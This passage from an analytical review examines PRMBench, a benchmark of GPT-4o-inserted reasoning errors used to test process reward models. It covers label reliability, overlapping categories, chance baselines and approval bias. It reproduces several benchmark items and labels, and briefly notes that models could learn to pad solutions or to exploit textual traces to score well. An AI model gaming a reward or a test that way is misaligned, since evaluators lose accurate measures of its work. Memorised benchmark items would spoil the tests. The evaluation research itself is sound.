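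This kind of error is relevant to models that review their own work while they reason, because they often announce a correction partway through a solution, and a critic has to check whether the new value is better than the old one. The example also contradicts an earlier step, so it could have been classified as a step contradiction.

### Sensitivity: missing conditions, traps and second solutions

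For *missing prerequisites*, GPT-4o had to leave out a premise, assumption or condition that the solution needs. The paper's example starts with the equation |x − 3| = 5, which has the solutions 8 and −2. GPT-4o changed the question to (√(x − 3))² = 5 and added a first step that treats this equation as a special form of the original. The rest of the solution is unchanged and again gives 8 and −2.

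But √(x − 3) is real only if x is at least 3, so −2 is not a solution. According to the stored explanation, the errors are in the first step, which drops this condition, and the last, which lists both values. The steps in between correctly solve |x − 3| = 5, so rechecking their arithmetic won't reveal the missing condition. To find it, the critic has to work out what the original question requires.

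*Deception* covers statements that look right but contain a subtle change that makes them false. The paper's example uses the mean value theorem, which says that a smooth function on an interval has a point where its slope equals its average slope over the interval. If a car averages 60 km/h over a trip, its speed is exactly 60 km/h at some moment.

The question in the example asks for a proof of the same claim for a function with three components, F(r) = (f(r), g(r), h(r)). It claims that for any r₁ and r₂ there is a point r* between them with

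F(r₁) − F(r₂) = (r₁ − r₂)∇F(r*),

where ∇F(r*) is the list of the three slopes at r*. The theorem does apply to each component separately, but it can give a different point for each, and there may be no single point that works for all three.

The original solution disproves the claim with the counterexample F(r) = (sin r, cos r, r) between 0 and π. The first component requires cos r* = 0, which means r* = π/2. The second requires sin r* = 2/π, or about 0.64, but the sine of π/2 is 1, so no point satisfies both.

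The flawed solution states that the mean value theorem extends to vector-valued functions. It then applies the extended theorem, checks each component, and concludes that the claim is proved. The whole argument depends on that one false statement, which is worded like a line from a textbook. The question is also misleading because it asks for a proof of something untrue. A critic that accepts the question as sound has no reason to reject a solution that does what was asked.

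The ninth category, *multi-solution consistency*, contains no errors. It pairs a problem with different correct solutions to see whether a critic accepts all of them. In the example, three pencils and an eraser cost $1.24, and five pencils and an eraser cost $1.82. Subtracting shows that two pencils cost 58 cents, so one costs 29 cents. The first solution takes six steps, while the second takes eleven to restate the problem, convert the prices to cents, solve the equations, and substitute the result back into both.

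A critic that has learned to penalise redundancy could reasonably mark parts of the pencil solution as errors, because it restates the question needlessly and checks an answer it has already found. In the redundant version of the lire problem, two steps that repeat a calculation "to confirm" it count as errors. The pencil solution's check does more, since it tests the answer against both conditions in the problem, while the lire steps only repeat a sum. But the critic still has to distinguish useful checks from redundant ones, and the definition of redundancy gives no rule for doing so.

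The multiple-solutions category has only 165 items, all error-free. A critic that approves every step gets a perfect score on it, so the category can show that a critic is too strict but not that it is too lenient. It also raises the average for the sensitivity group. On the PRMBench leaderboard, GPT-4o scores 62.5 for missing prerequisites, 65.7 for deception and 99.2 for multiple solutions, an average of 75.8. Without multiple solutions, the average would be 64.1.

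### How GPT-4o wrote the errors

Song and colleagues took their correct solutions from PRM800K, the dataset of labelled steps that Lightman and colleagues released. This is why many items contain conversational steps such as "That's true" or "Right". The vector problem looks like an exception, because the MATH problems in PRM800K ask for a short answer rather than a proof.

Llemma-PRM800k-7B, one of the PRMs that Song and colleagues tested, was trained on PRM800K, which PRMBench draws on. It may therefore have seen the original versions of some solutions, with their steps labeled as correct. Since most steps in a flawed version can be copies of the original ones, the model could appear better at accepting sound steps than it would on new material.

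For each item, GPT-4o received a problem, its answer, a correct solution and the definition of one kind of error. The prompt for redundancy also contained two worked examples. GPT-4o could change the question, rewrite steps or add new ones, and the result was supposed to look plausible while being incorrect. It then had to return a record with these parts:

- the original and the modified question
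- the original and the modified solution
- the numbers of the steps it had changed
- the numbers of the steps that were wrong
- an explanation of the error.

So GPT-4o wrote both the errors and the first version of the labels. People only checked a sample afterwards, whereas in MR-GSM8K and MR-Ben they read every solution and located the first error themselves. GPT-4o was also one of the critics tested on the finished benchmark, which might favour it if it recognises its own style of error more easily.

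The instructions required every wrong step to be among the changed steps, which is awkward for missing prerequisites. In the square-root example, the last step is worded as it was in the original solution and is wrong only because the question has changed. GPT-4o had to either count an unchanged sentence as changed or leave it off the list of errors, although the prompt told it to judge all steps against the new question.

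PRMBench also needs labels for the steps that follow an error, unlike ProcessBench, where the task is only to find the first error. The prompt defines the list only as steps with "hallucinations or errors", so GPT-4o had to decide whether to include steps such as the addition in the lire solution, which correctly gives $1,375 but comes after a made-up fee.

One worked example in the prompt, the redundant version of the lire problem, has a questionable label. Steps 4 and 7 repeat earlier calculations, and the explanation mentions those two steps, but the list of errors also includes step 8, "That's the final answer". That sentence comes from the original solution, where it counted as correct. GPT-4o had this example in its prompt when it wrote redundant solutions, which may have led it to list harmless remarks as errors.

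### How reliable are the labels?

Song and colleagues first filtered out records in the wrong format. The prompt set several requirements that a program can check, such as having no empty lists and numbering steps from 1. These filters can't detect bad mathematics or a label on the wrong step.

Five volunteers then reviewed 10% of the items, or about 620. They judged whether each modification was correct and reasonable, and whether the new solution differed from the original. More than 92% of the items passed the first test and more than 98% the second. The second test is fairly easy to pass, because a solution needs only one statement that the original doesn't contain.

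If the sample is representative, up to 8% of the whole benchmark, or nearly 500 items, may have a faulty modification. That isn't unusual for a dataset of this size, and it shouldn't matter much when one critic is far better than another. It matters more when two critics' scores are close, or when a critic is so good that faulty items make up a large share of its apparent mistakes.

The 92% also refers to whole items, not individual step labels, and an item with a reasonable modification can still have a few questionable labels. In the cosine problem discussed earlier, the error is a detour through a formula for sums of sines. According to the stored explanation, it runs from step 8 to step 13, but the labels also mark steps 14 and 15 as wrong.

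| Step | Content | Label | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Proposes the formula for a sum of sines | Negative | Bad advice, not a factual claim |
| 9 | States the formula | Negative | Yes |
| 10–11 | Apply it to the two angles | Negative | Yes |
| 12–13 | Evaluate the result as √2 | Negative | No, it is about 1.31 |
| 14 | Notes that this doesn't help find the product | Negative | Yes |
| 15 | Gives the answer as 1/8 | Negative | Yes, but without a derivation |
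| 16 | Concludes that the mistake didn't change the answer | Positive | Yes |

Only steps 12 and 13 state something false. There are arguments for the negative labels on steps 9 to 11, which belong to a useless detour, and on step 15, which skips the work that would justify its answer. But the negative label on step 14 is hard to defend, since that step correctly identifies the problem with the preceding ones. A critic that sensibly approved step 14 would lose credit.

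The item is also in the counterfactual category, although most of its negative steps are true. To match these labels, a critic has to reject steps that are irrelevant or unsupported, as well as those that are false. GPT-4o matched 15 of the 16 labels, disagreeing only on step 16. That is an impressive result by the benchmark's standard, but one of those matches was GPT-4o's rejection of step 14.

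The published examples are too few to support an estimate of the error rate, and Song and colleagues may have picked them because they are short or easy to explain. Two of them also served as examples in prompts. The examples do show that the labels partly depend on how GPT-4o interpreted its instructions, and that reviewers who looked at whole items could have missed some doubtful labels.

### Size and composition

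PRMBench has 6,216 items with 83,456 labelled steps, an average of 13.4 steps per solution. Of these items, 165 are error-free, and the other 6,051 are spread across the eight kinds of flaw, an average of about 756 each.

PRMBench's 6,216 items are probably based on a much smaller number of different problems. The x² problem appears in four of the error categories and the lire problem in three. If GPT-4o made one version of each source solution for every kind of flaw, about 756 source solutions would have been enough. Reusing problems makes the categories easier to compare, but a critic that misunderstands one problem may fail on several items, so the items provide less independent evidence than 6,216 separate problems would.

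The share of negative steps can be worked out from the published results. A critic's overall accuracy is a weighted average of its *positive accuracy*, the share of positive steps it accepts, and its *negative accuracy*, the share of negative steps it flags. If p is the share of steps with a positive label, then

accuracy = p × positive accuracy + (1 − p) × negative accuracy.

For the PRM ReasonEval-7B, the three published figures are 83.8%, 95.5% and 21.2%. Solving for p, the share of positive steps, gives 0.84, so about 16% are negative, or roughly 2.1 wrong steps per solution.

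Calculated the same way for each category, the share of negative steps is about 27% in the circular solutions, about 20% in those with counterfactual steps or missing prerequisites, and 17% in the deceptive ones. In the other four error categories it is between 11% and 13%. The difference is probably because a circular argument usually takes several steps to complete, while a contradiction can occur in a single line.

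These differences affect *PRMScore*, the benchmark's main measure, because half of it is the F1 score on negative steps. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged steps that are really negative) with recall (the share of negative steps that the critic flags). Suppose a critic flags half of all steps at random. Its recall would be about 50% in every category, but its precision would equal the share of negative steps. Its F1 score on negative steps would therefore be about 0.35 for circular logic and 0.18 for step contradiction. Negative accuracy doesn't depend on the share of negative steps, so it is better for comparing how often a critic catches different kinds of error.

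Wrong steps occur at many points in the solutions. In every category they are most common at step 5 and gradually become rarer after that, so a critic can't do well simply by flagging the last few lines. It can usually compare the error with some correct reasoning, as in the x² example, where step 8 contradicts a substitution at step 5.

PRMBench's eight error categories are roughly equal in size by design, so their sizes don't reflect how often models make each kind of error. If models rarely argue in circles but often miscalculate, a critic's average score would give circular logic too much weight. Anyone choosing a critic for a particular generator would do better to weight the score for each error category by how often that generator makes such errors.

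### Later benchmarks with similar categories

Other benchmarks have since adopted or adapted this scheme. Song and colleagues made a version for science subjects, PRMBench-STEM. Its physics results cover the eight kinds of flaw but leave out the multi-solution category, where a model could get a perfect score by approving everything.

*MedPRMBench* (2026) applies the approach to medical reasoning and distinguishes 14 types of error. It keeps the simplicity group and its two categories, redundancy and circular logic. Redundancy is arguably harder to define in medicine than in algebra, because a doctor may have good reason to rule out a dangerous diagnosis a second time.

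*Benchmarking Fine-Grained Error Detection in Multimodal Reasoning* introduces PRMBench-V, which tests critics of models that reason about images as well as text. It has 907 queries, each annotated with nine types of error, and 8,163 test cases, or nine per query. Every type of error occurs with the same questions, so if a critic does worse on one category, the reason can't be that its questions were harder.

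## Do the categories pick out distinct and real kinds of error?

A low score in one of PRMBench's categories is informative only if the category is distinct from the others and models make errors of that kind. Redundancy and circular logic seem to test separate abilities, but it is doubtful that redundancy is an error, and several of the categories for false steps are hard to tell apart.

### Is a redundant step an error?

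Song and colleagues penalise redundant steps because they use computing time and make the core of a problem harder to see. Redundant steps also matter in training, because a model rewarded for steps that a critic approves may learn to pad its solutions if the critic approves padding. Zeng and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a solution was right, so they told MR-GSM8K's annotators to accept unnecessary steps that did no harm.

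The two rules give opposite results for the redundant version of the lire problem.

| Step | Content | Does the solution need it? | PRMBench label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets x = 1,000,000 × 1.50/1,200 | Yes | Positive |
| 2 | Notes that there are two ways to calculate this | No | Positive |
| 3 | 1.50/1,200 = 0.00125 | Yes | Positive |
| 4 | Repeats step 3 as a check | No | Negative |
| 5 | Sets x = 1,000,000 × 0.00125 | Yes | Positive |
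| 6 | x = 1,250 | Yes | Positive |
| 7 | Repeats the multiplication as a check | No | Negative |
| 8 | "That's the final answer" | No | Negative |
| 9 | Gives the answer in a full sentence | Arguably not | Positive |

An annotator following the MR-GSM8K manual would accept this solution and enter "N/A" for the first error step, but PRMBench counts three errors in it. A critic that approves all nine steps is therefore correct under MR-GSM8K but misses all three errors under PRMBench.

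PRMBench defines a step as redundant if the solution stays correct without it, but the labels don't follow directly from that definition either. Step 2 meets the definition as clearly as step 8, but only step 8 has a negative label. Steps 3 and 4 contain the same calculation, so a reader could delete either one, and the definition gives no reason to mark the second as the error rather than the first.

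Rechecking a result is also often sensible. If step 3 had contained a slip, the model could have caught it in step 4, and there is no way to tell in advance whether a check will find anything. A critic that has learned to reject such checks might make models less likely to correct themselves.

Much of the dispute goes away if critics score correctness and redundancy separately, as Song and colleagues already ask prompted models to do. In their prompt's worked example, a solution states "So x=1250" twice, and the second statement gets the highest score for both validity and redundancy, since it is true but adds nothing. The example also gives the highest redundancy score to the closing sentence, which is step 9 in the table above and has a positive label there, so the prompt and the labels are inconsistent about what counts as redundant.

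Combining the two judgements into one negative label hides whether a critic accepted a false statement or only an unnecessary one. Redundant solutions contain about 11% of PRMBench's negative steps, so this has a limited effect on the overall score. Still, anyone who needs a critic to find mistakes should probably ignore the redundancy score, while those who want shorter solutions should look at it separately.

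### Categories that overlap

Some of PRMBench's categories contain others. PRMBench defines domain inconsistency and confident hallucination as special types of counterfactual error, and circular logic as a form of redundancy. The overlap doesn't make the scoring wrong, because a critic only has to accept or reject steps, not name the category, but it does make category scores harder to interpret. A critic with a low score for domain inconsistency may be poor at spotting false statements of any kind.

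Several of the published examples would fit elsewhere as well as they fit their own category, or better.

| Example | PRMBench category | Other descriptions that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a 10% transaction fee | Counterfactual | Unsupported premise |
| Replacing x³ with ∛x | Domain inconsistency | Counterfactual |
| "Correcting" 1,250 to 12,500 | Confident hallucination | Step contradiction, miscalculation |
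| Extending the mean value theorem to vectors | Deception | Counterfactual, domain inconsistency, missing prerequisite |
| Assuming x³ − 2x + 1 = 2 to verify it | Circular logic | Unsupported premise |

The mean value theorem example fits four categories. According to the stored explanation, the solution ignores the restrictions on the theorem. It can be classed as a counterfactual error, because leaving out an important constraint is one of the listed sources of such errors, or as a missing prerequisite, because a condition is missing. It also fits domain inconsistency, because the theorem holds for functions with a single component, and deception, because the false version looks like a textbook statement.

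Such overlap is hard to avoid because the categories describe different aspects of a step. "Counterfactual" is about whether the step is true, "contradiction" is about how it relates to other steps, and "confident" is about its tone. One false sentence can have all three properties. "Deception" is about how convincing the step looks, but GPT-4o had to make the errors in every category look plausible, so if it succeeded, every category contains deceptive errors.

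The transaction fee is an awkward example of a counterfactual step for a different reason. It contradicts nothing in the problem, and such fees exist. It fits the definition only because the category also includes erroneous assumptions. A critic can reject the fee just by comparing the step with the question, but needs outside knowledge to catch an error based on an outdated theory, which belongs to the same category. A single score for counterfactual steps therefore mixes two rather different skills.

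Circular logic doesn't fit well under redundancy. A reader can delete redundant steps and keep a correct solution. But in the circular version of the x² problem, steps 8 to 11 assume the result and claim to verify it, and deleting them leaves a conclusion with no argument. Circular steps seem to commonly replace a derivation in this category. Redundant solutions in PRMBench average 15.3 steps, while circular ones average only 10.3. Adding a loop would make a solution longer, so GPT-4o must often have replaced part of the original argument with something shorter.

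The published scores offer a rough check on which categories measure separate abilities. If two categories test different skills, some models should do well on one and badly on the other. Across the 14 PRMs that Song and colleagues tested, the PRMScores for counterfactual steps and deception have a correlation of 0.99, and those for step contradiction and domain inconsistency have a correlation of 0.98. The correlation between redundancy and circular logic is only 0.27, although PRMBench puts them in the same group.

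Fourteen models are a small sample, and several come from the same family. Two categories can rank critics in the same order even if one is much harder than the other, so they are not necessarily interchangeable. But the correlations suggest that the eight error categories measure considerably fewer than eight separate abilities. The correlations also give little support for grouping redundancy with circular logic under "simplicity".

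Broader categories would reduce the overlap. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026), which tests critics on reasoning about images, groups contradictions, circular arguments and unsupported inferences as logical fallacies. The transaction fee and the circular x² solution would both fit easily in that category. But developers would learn less from a low score about what to fix.

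### How far to trust the labels

Several true steps in the cosine problem have negative labels, which shows how much a few doubtful labels can matter. Only step 12 introduces a new error, giving sin(π/4) as 1 and cos(π/8) as √2/2. Step 13 correctly multiplies those wrong values.

The final value of 1/8 in step 15 is also right. The stored explanation attributes this to "fortunate errors", but luck has nothing to do with it. Step 15 drops the detour and returns to the product from step 6, for which

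sin²(π/8) × sin²(3π/8) = (sin(π/8) × cos(π/8))² = (½ sin(π/4))² = 1/8.

The solution skips this derivation, so the negative label on step 15 is defensible. But steps 9, 10, 11 and 14 are true, and nothing in them is counterfactual. Giving those four steps positive labels changes the four critics' results as follows:

| Critic | Steps judged correctly, original labels | With steps 9, 10, 11 and 14 positive |
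|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15 of 16 | 11 of 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 10 of 16 | 12 of 16 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 9 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 8 of 16 | 12 of 16 |

GPT-4o falls from first place to last, and ReasonEval-7B, a small open PRM, rises from third to first. This is one of 6,216 items, and most of the other published examples have labels that are easier to defend. But it is worrying that the ranking depends on how irrelevant true statements are labelled, especially because GPT-4o wrote both the solution and the first version of its labels.

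The human check supports the categories better than the step labels, because the five volunteers judged whole items. They could approve a modification only if the solution looked realistic, was definitely wrong, and contained an error that fit its category. More than 92% of the items passed, so GPT-4o usually produced the kind of error Song and colleagues wanted.

However, the reviewers knew the intended category and only had to confirm it. Someone who approved the mean value theorem example as deception would probably have approved it as domain inconsistency too. A better test of whether the categories are distinct would be to hide the intended category, have several people choose one of the eight, and measure how often they agree.

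Song and colleagues also tested people on the benchmark. Three volunteers, each with a bachelor's degree or equivalent, judged 450 items, 50 from each category. Their PRMScore was 83.8, while the best models scored 68.8. People could hardly do this well if the labels were arbitrary, so most labels must reflect something a careful reader can see.

The gap between the volunteers' score of 83.8 and 100 is harder to explain. Suppose the 8% of items that failed the human check were the only faulty ones, and that every negative label in those items was on the wrong step. A perfect critic would then match 92% of the negative labels, and its PRMScore would be about 95. The volunteers scored 11 points lower. Some of that difference is surely due to their mistakes, but some may come from faulty step labels in items that passed the check.

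There are other reasons to treat 83.8 as a rough reference point. Each volunteer handled three categories, so every category score comes from a single person. The difference between 80.2 on redundancy, the volunteers' lowest result, and 86.1 on confident hallucination may only mean that one volunteer was more careful than another. With one person per item, we also can't measure agreement. And a volunteer who works through 50 redundant solutions may soon realise what to look for, which would make the comparison with models somewhat unfair.

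### Errors that models make unprompted

A category can be clearly defined and correctly labelled and still describe an error that models rarely make. For *LSR-BEN*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected ordinary solutions first and had people sort the errors afterwards.

Fifteen models wrote the solutions to questions in four sciences and five kinds of logical reasoning, such as deduction and analogy. One of them, Qwen3-32B, also split all the solutions into steps of similar size. Three annotators then marked the first error in each solution, chose its type and explained what was wrong. When they disagreed, they read one another's explanations and could revise their answers, for up to two rounds. Sun and colleagues kept 3,595 solutions and discarded about 15%, either because no two annotators agreed even after these rounds or because the annotators found no error although the final answer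 was wrong. All three annotators eventually agreed on 76% of the solutions that were kept.

This shows that people can sort natural errors by type, a task that Zheng and colleagues considered intractable for ProcessBench. But LSR-Ben has only five types, and the annotators could persuade each other, so the agreement rate doesn't show how often they would have chosen the same type independently.

The types are defined by what goes wrong. A *knowledge-based* error introduces false outside knowledge, while a *factual* error contradicts the problem, for example by placing John in London when the problem places him in New York. A *computational* error is a miscalculation, and a *logical* error is a conclusion that doesn't follow from the available information. The fifth type covers everything else. The table shows how common each type is and how often critics missed it, meaning that they accepted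 the faulty step and all the steps before it. The results are averages for the four best PRMs and the four best prompted models.

| Type of first error | Share of errors (%) | Missed by PRMs (%) | Missed by prompted models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-based | 12.1 | 67.2 | 28.9 |
| Factual | 9.4 | 51.2 | 22.1 |
| Computational | 8.8 | 54.7 | 36.3 |
| Logical | 65.1 | 50.5 | 25.1 |
| Other | 4.6 | 46.8 | 33.1 |

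All four PRMs missed knowledge-based errors more often than any other type. Only two of the four prompted models were worst at computational errors, although Sun and colleagues also conclude that prompted models in general are. Kimi K2 missed 55% of computational errors and GPT-5.5 missed 43%, while DeepSeek-V3.2 missed 19%, its lowest rate for any type. These models ran with extended reasoning switched off, which may have hurt them most on calculations.

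Prompted models flagged a step before the real error in 28.6% of flawed solutions, compared with 22.7% for the PRMs. Both kinds of critic scored much lower on LSR-Ben than on the mathematics problems in ProcessBench. The F1 score of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the best PRM, fell from 78.3 to 37.4, and that of Gemini 3.8 Flash from 83.4 to 63.8. Extended reasoning raised GPT-5.5's score on LSR-Ben from 50.1 to 58.9 but hardly raised Gemini's.

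PRMBench has no category for plain miscalculation. Computational errors make up 46.5% of the first errors in LSR-Ben's chemistry solutions, and MR-GSM8K's annotation manual mentions them before any other kind of error. PRMBench does contain some, such as the "correction" from 1,250 to 12,500, but it classifies that one by its confident tone. A developer therefore can't tell from any one of PRMBench's category scores whether a critic can check arithmetic.

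LSR-Ben has the opposite weakness, because it puts almost two thirds of its errors in a single logical type. In analogical and abductive reasoning, the share is about 94%. Contradictions, circular arguments and missing conditions would presumably all fall under this type, so LSR-Ben can't show how common each is. It also has no category for redundancy, and its annotators looked only for the first error. Its figures may not apply to mathematics, since its questions come from other fields.

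### Does skill at finding inserted errors carry over?

Sun and colleagues also report ProcessBench results for seven of the PRMs that Song and colleagues tested on PRMBench. Both benchmarks cover mathematics, but the errors in ProcessBench are natural. The seven PRMs' overall scores on the two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.86, so PRMs that are good at finding the errors GPT-4o wrote for PRMBench tend to be good at finding natural ones. Much of this correlation is due to two Qwen models, which score highest on both benchmarks. Without them, it falls to 0.49. The comparison also doesn't show whether a critic's score in an individual category predicts how well it will handle natural errors of the same kind.

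Attempts to train models on inserted errors have been less encouraging. Zeng and colleagues gave GPT-4 correct GSM8K solutions and told it to put a realistic error into a random step and continue the solution from that error. Experts judged over 90% of a sample of this training data accurate. Occasionally GPT-4 failed to create an error. In one case it changed 8/3 to 2 and 2/3, which is the same number, and described the change as a mistake.

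Zeng and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-2-70B on about 5,000 of these flawed solutions and 4,000 correct ones, and tested it on MR-GSM8K, whose errors are natural. The model found the first error step in only 21% of flawed solutions and gave the right reason in 6%. It rejected 73% of the flawed solutions but also 68% of the correct ones, so its verdicts were barely better than guessing. The inserted errors may not explain these results, because Llama 2 was already a fairly weak model and Zeng and colleagues didn't train a second model on natural errors for comparison.

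*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) makes a more direct comparison, testing models on both injected errors and the kind of errors a trained model makes itself. Training with injected errors did not teach the models to correct themselves. This result is a limited reason for caution about PRMBench, because a critic judges another model's work and doesn't have to repair it.

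Inserted errors can also leave traces unrelated to the reasoning. In PRMBench's contradiction example, the word "Incorrectly" marks the error, and the cosine solution ends by referring to "the mistake". *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) describes a similar problem with one of its own edits, which deletes the last quarter of a solution and adds the final answer back, leaving a visible break in the text. A critic could learn to notice such traces and would then perform better on the benchmark than in use.

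### Why researchers still insert errors

The main argument for inserting errors is that it allows different kinds of error to be compared. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), a study of human readers, used inserted errors because natural ones are hard to control when the same problem has to appear in several formats. LSR-Ben illustrates the difficulty, since more than half of its computational errors come from chemistry and about 40% of its knowledge-based errors come from biology. PRMs miss many of the knowledge-based errors, which could be because of the type of error or because the PRMs have little knowledge of biology. The training data for two of the four PRMs came only from mathematics.

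PRMBench largely avoids this problem because it can put different errors into the same question. It also has hundreds of examples of flaws that might take a long time to collect from ordinary solutions. Its design is better than MR-Ben's for testing whether a critic reacts differently to a contradiction and a missing condition.

Song and colleagues controlled only some of the differences between categories. On average, the first error comes at step 4.9 of about 10 in circular solutions and at step 11.4 of about 14 in solutions with confident errors. They also found that PRMs such as Math-Shepherd-7B and ReasonEval-7B are better at catching errors that come later. Of the error categories, PRMs score highest on average on confident errors, perhaps partly because these errors come late.

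The final answer also varies. The redundant lire solution still gives $1,250, while the version with the transaction fee gives $1,375. A critic that solves the problem itself can detect that the second solution is wrong without identifying why. The image-reasoning benchmark in *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* prevents this by inserting one kind of error at a time and keeping the final answer correct. The human-reader study checked its material more thoroughly, with researchers verifying by hand that each of its 42 flawed solutions contained exactly one intended error. Checking all of PRMBench that way would take a lot of work, but even a few hundred such items per category, with the errors at similar positions, would make its category scores considerably easier to trust.

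## How strongly do critics lean towards calling steps correct?

A critic can miss an error because it can't tell sound steps from wrong ones, or because it approves most steps regardless of their content. A stricter threshold can reduce the second tendency, called *positive-label bias*. Song and colleagues conclude that PRMs often favour positive verdicts. Their figures support this for several open PRMs, but the size of the bias depends heavily on how it is measured. On MR-GSM8K, most general models favoured negative verdicts.

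### Why accuracy hides the lean

About 84.2% of the steps in PRMBench are correct, so a critic that approves every step would reach that accuracy without finding any errors.

Only three of the 25 critics in the main results beat the 84.2% accuracy of calling every step correct. Two are PRMs from the Qwen2.5-Math family, and the third is a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The Llama model catches just 15% of wrong steps. RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B, an open PRM, accepts 800 of the 842 sound steps but also 137 of the 158 wrong ones, for an accuracy of 82.0%. GPT-4o finds 92 of the wrong steps, more than four times as many, but its accuracy is only 79.0% because it also flags 144 sound steps.

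PRMScore is meant to correct for this. It averages two F1 scores, one that treats sound steps as the target and one that treats wrong steps as the target:

PRMScore = ½ F1_pos + ½ F1_neg.

Song and colleagues say they chose the weights to separate the models as much as possible, but they give them only as symbols. Equal weights reproduce the published scores. For example, GPT-4o's F1_pos of 86.9 and F1_neg of 46.7 average to its published score of 66.8.

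The MR-Score addresses the same problem with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Zeng and colleagues chose it because many models called nearly every solution correct or nearly every solution wrong. Guessing always gives an MCC of about zero, but the PRMScore from guessing varies, so a chance-level PRMScore is harder to recognise.

### What would guessing score?

Suppose a critic ignores the content of the steps and accepts a share a of them at random. If p is the share of steps that are sound, its expected F1 scores are roughly

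F1_pos = 2pa / (p + a)

F1_neg = 2(1 − p)(1 − a) / ((1 − p) + (1 − a)).

With p = 0.842, as in PRMBench, four simple strategies give these results:

| Strategy | Accuracy (%) | F1_pos | F1_neg | PRMScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every step | 84.2 | 91.4 | 0 | 45.7 |
| Flip a coin | 50.0 | 62.7 | 24.0 | 43.4 |
| Accept 84.2% of steps at random | 73.4 | 84.2 | 15.8 | 50.0 |
| Reject every step | 15.8 | 0 | 27.3 | 13.6 |

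Blind guessing can be expected to score at most 50, and only if the guesser knows what share of steps are sound and accepts that share. Accepting more or fewer steps lowers the expected score.

Song and colleagues report that some models do worse than random guessing, which their comparison table lists with 50% accuracy on sound steps, 50% on wrong steps and a PRMScore of 50.0. A critic with those accuracies would score 50 on a benchmark with equal numbers of sound and wrong steps, but about 43 on PRMBench. In the current main results, three critics score below 50 and none scores below 43.4.

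A better test is to add a critic's positive accuracy to its negative accuracy. Blind guessing gives a sum of 100%, so a higher sum means that the verdicts carry some information. Math-Shepherd-7B has the lowest PRMScore of the 14 PRMs, 47.0, but its sum is 112.6%, so it does better than chance. MetaMath-7B, prompted to act as a critic, has a higher PRMScore of 49.7, even though its sum is exactly 100.0%, the same as blind guessing.

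The baselines also change with the share of wrong steps, so comparing PRMScores across benchmarks is risky. In PRMBench-STEM, the version for science subjects, around 36% to 37% of steps are wrong. A critic that approves everything would score about 39 there, compared with 46 on PRMBench. Song and colleagues note that PRMs do worse on the science questions, averaging about 55 to 56, compared with 57.7 on PRMBench. The different mix of steps could by itself cause a drop of that size, so the drop doesn't show that the PRMs are worse at judging science.

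### Accuracy on sound steps and on wrong steps

Reporting the two accuracies separately makes the differences between critics much clearer. The first two columns of numbers below come from Song and colleagues (2025), and the share of all steps accepted and the MCC are calculated from them.

| Critic | Positive accuracy (%) | Negative accuracy (%) | All steps accepted (%) | PRMScore | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
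| RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B | 95.0 | 13.0 | 94 | 54.2 | 0.12 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5 | 21.2 | 93 | 60.1 | 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 95.4 | 30.6 | 91 | 65.5 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 93.8 | 38.7 | 89 | 68.2 | 0.37 |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 51.5 | 61.1 | 50 | 47.0 | 0.09 |
| MetaMath-7B (prompted) | 90.9 | 9.1 | 91 | 49.7 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o (prompted) | 82.9 | 58.2 | 76 | 66.8 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (prompted) | 89.0 | 49.8 | 83 | 68.8 | 0.38 |

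All of the 25 critics except Math-Shepherd have higher positive accuracy than negative accuracy. On average, the 14 PRMs accept 82.4% of sound steps and flag 35.5% of wrong ones. The four proprietary models, from OpenAI and Google, accept 85.3% and flag 55.2%.

The gap between the two accuracies, which Song and colleagues treat as a sign of bias, also depends on how rare errors are. When errors are rare, any critic that flags about the right number of steps but often flags correct ones will have a low negative accuracy and a high positive accuracy. For example, the blind guesser that accepts 84.2% of steps has a gap of 68 points, although it approves exactly as many steps as it should. To reach 75% on both accuracies, a critic would have to flag a third of all steps, about twice as many as are wrong.

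Another measure compares the share of steps a critic accepts with the 84% that are sound. By this measure, six of the 14 PRMs clearly accept too many steps. ReasonEval-7B, the two RLHFlow models, the two Qwen models and Pure-PRM-7B accept between 87% and 94%. Two Skywork models come close to the true share, and the remaining six PRMs accept too few steps. All four proprietary models also accept less than 84%.

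On PRMBench, GPT-4o flags 236 of every 1,000 steps when only 158 are wrong, so it doesn't lean towards approval. About 60% of its flags are false alarms, and it misses errors mainly because it has trouble telling which steps are wrong. RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B has the same trouble and also leans towards approval. It flags only 63 steps in 1,000, and two thirds of those flags are false alarms. Its approval is weak evidence that a step is correct, since 14.7% of the steps it accepts are wrong, compared with 15.8% of all steps.

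GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B have PRMScores within two points of each other and almost equal MCCs, but GPT-4o flags more steps as wrong. In 1,000 steps, it finds 92 errors and raises 144 false alarms, while the Qwen model finds 61 errors and raises 52 false alarms. GPT-4o would suit someone who rechecks every flagged step by hand, but the Qwen model would be better if each flag meant throwing a solution away.

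Song and colleagues compared each critic's results on flawed and fully correct solutions to the same questions. Their similarity measure is 100 minus the difference, so a high value suggests that the inserted errors hardly changed the critic's verdicts. RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B scored 95.0 and ReasonEval-7B 91.6, while GPT-4o scored 76.6. The printed formula compares accuracies, under which a critic that approves every step would score only about 84. A value of 95 makes more sense if the measure compares the share of steps the critic accepted in each solution, in which case RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B treated sound and flawed solutions almost alike.

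### Two results for Skywork-PRM-7B

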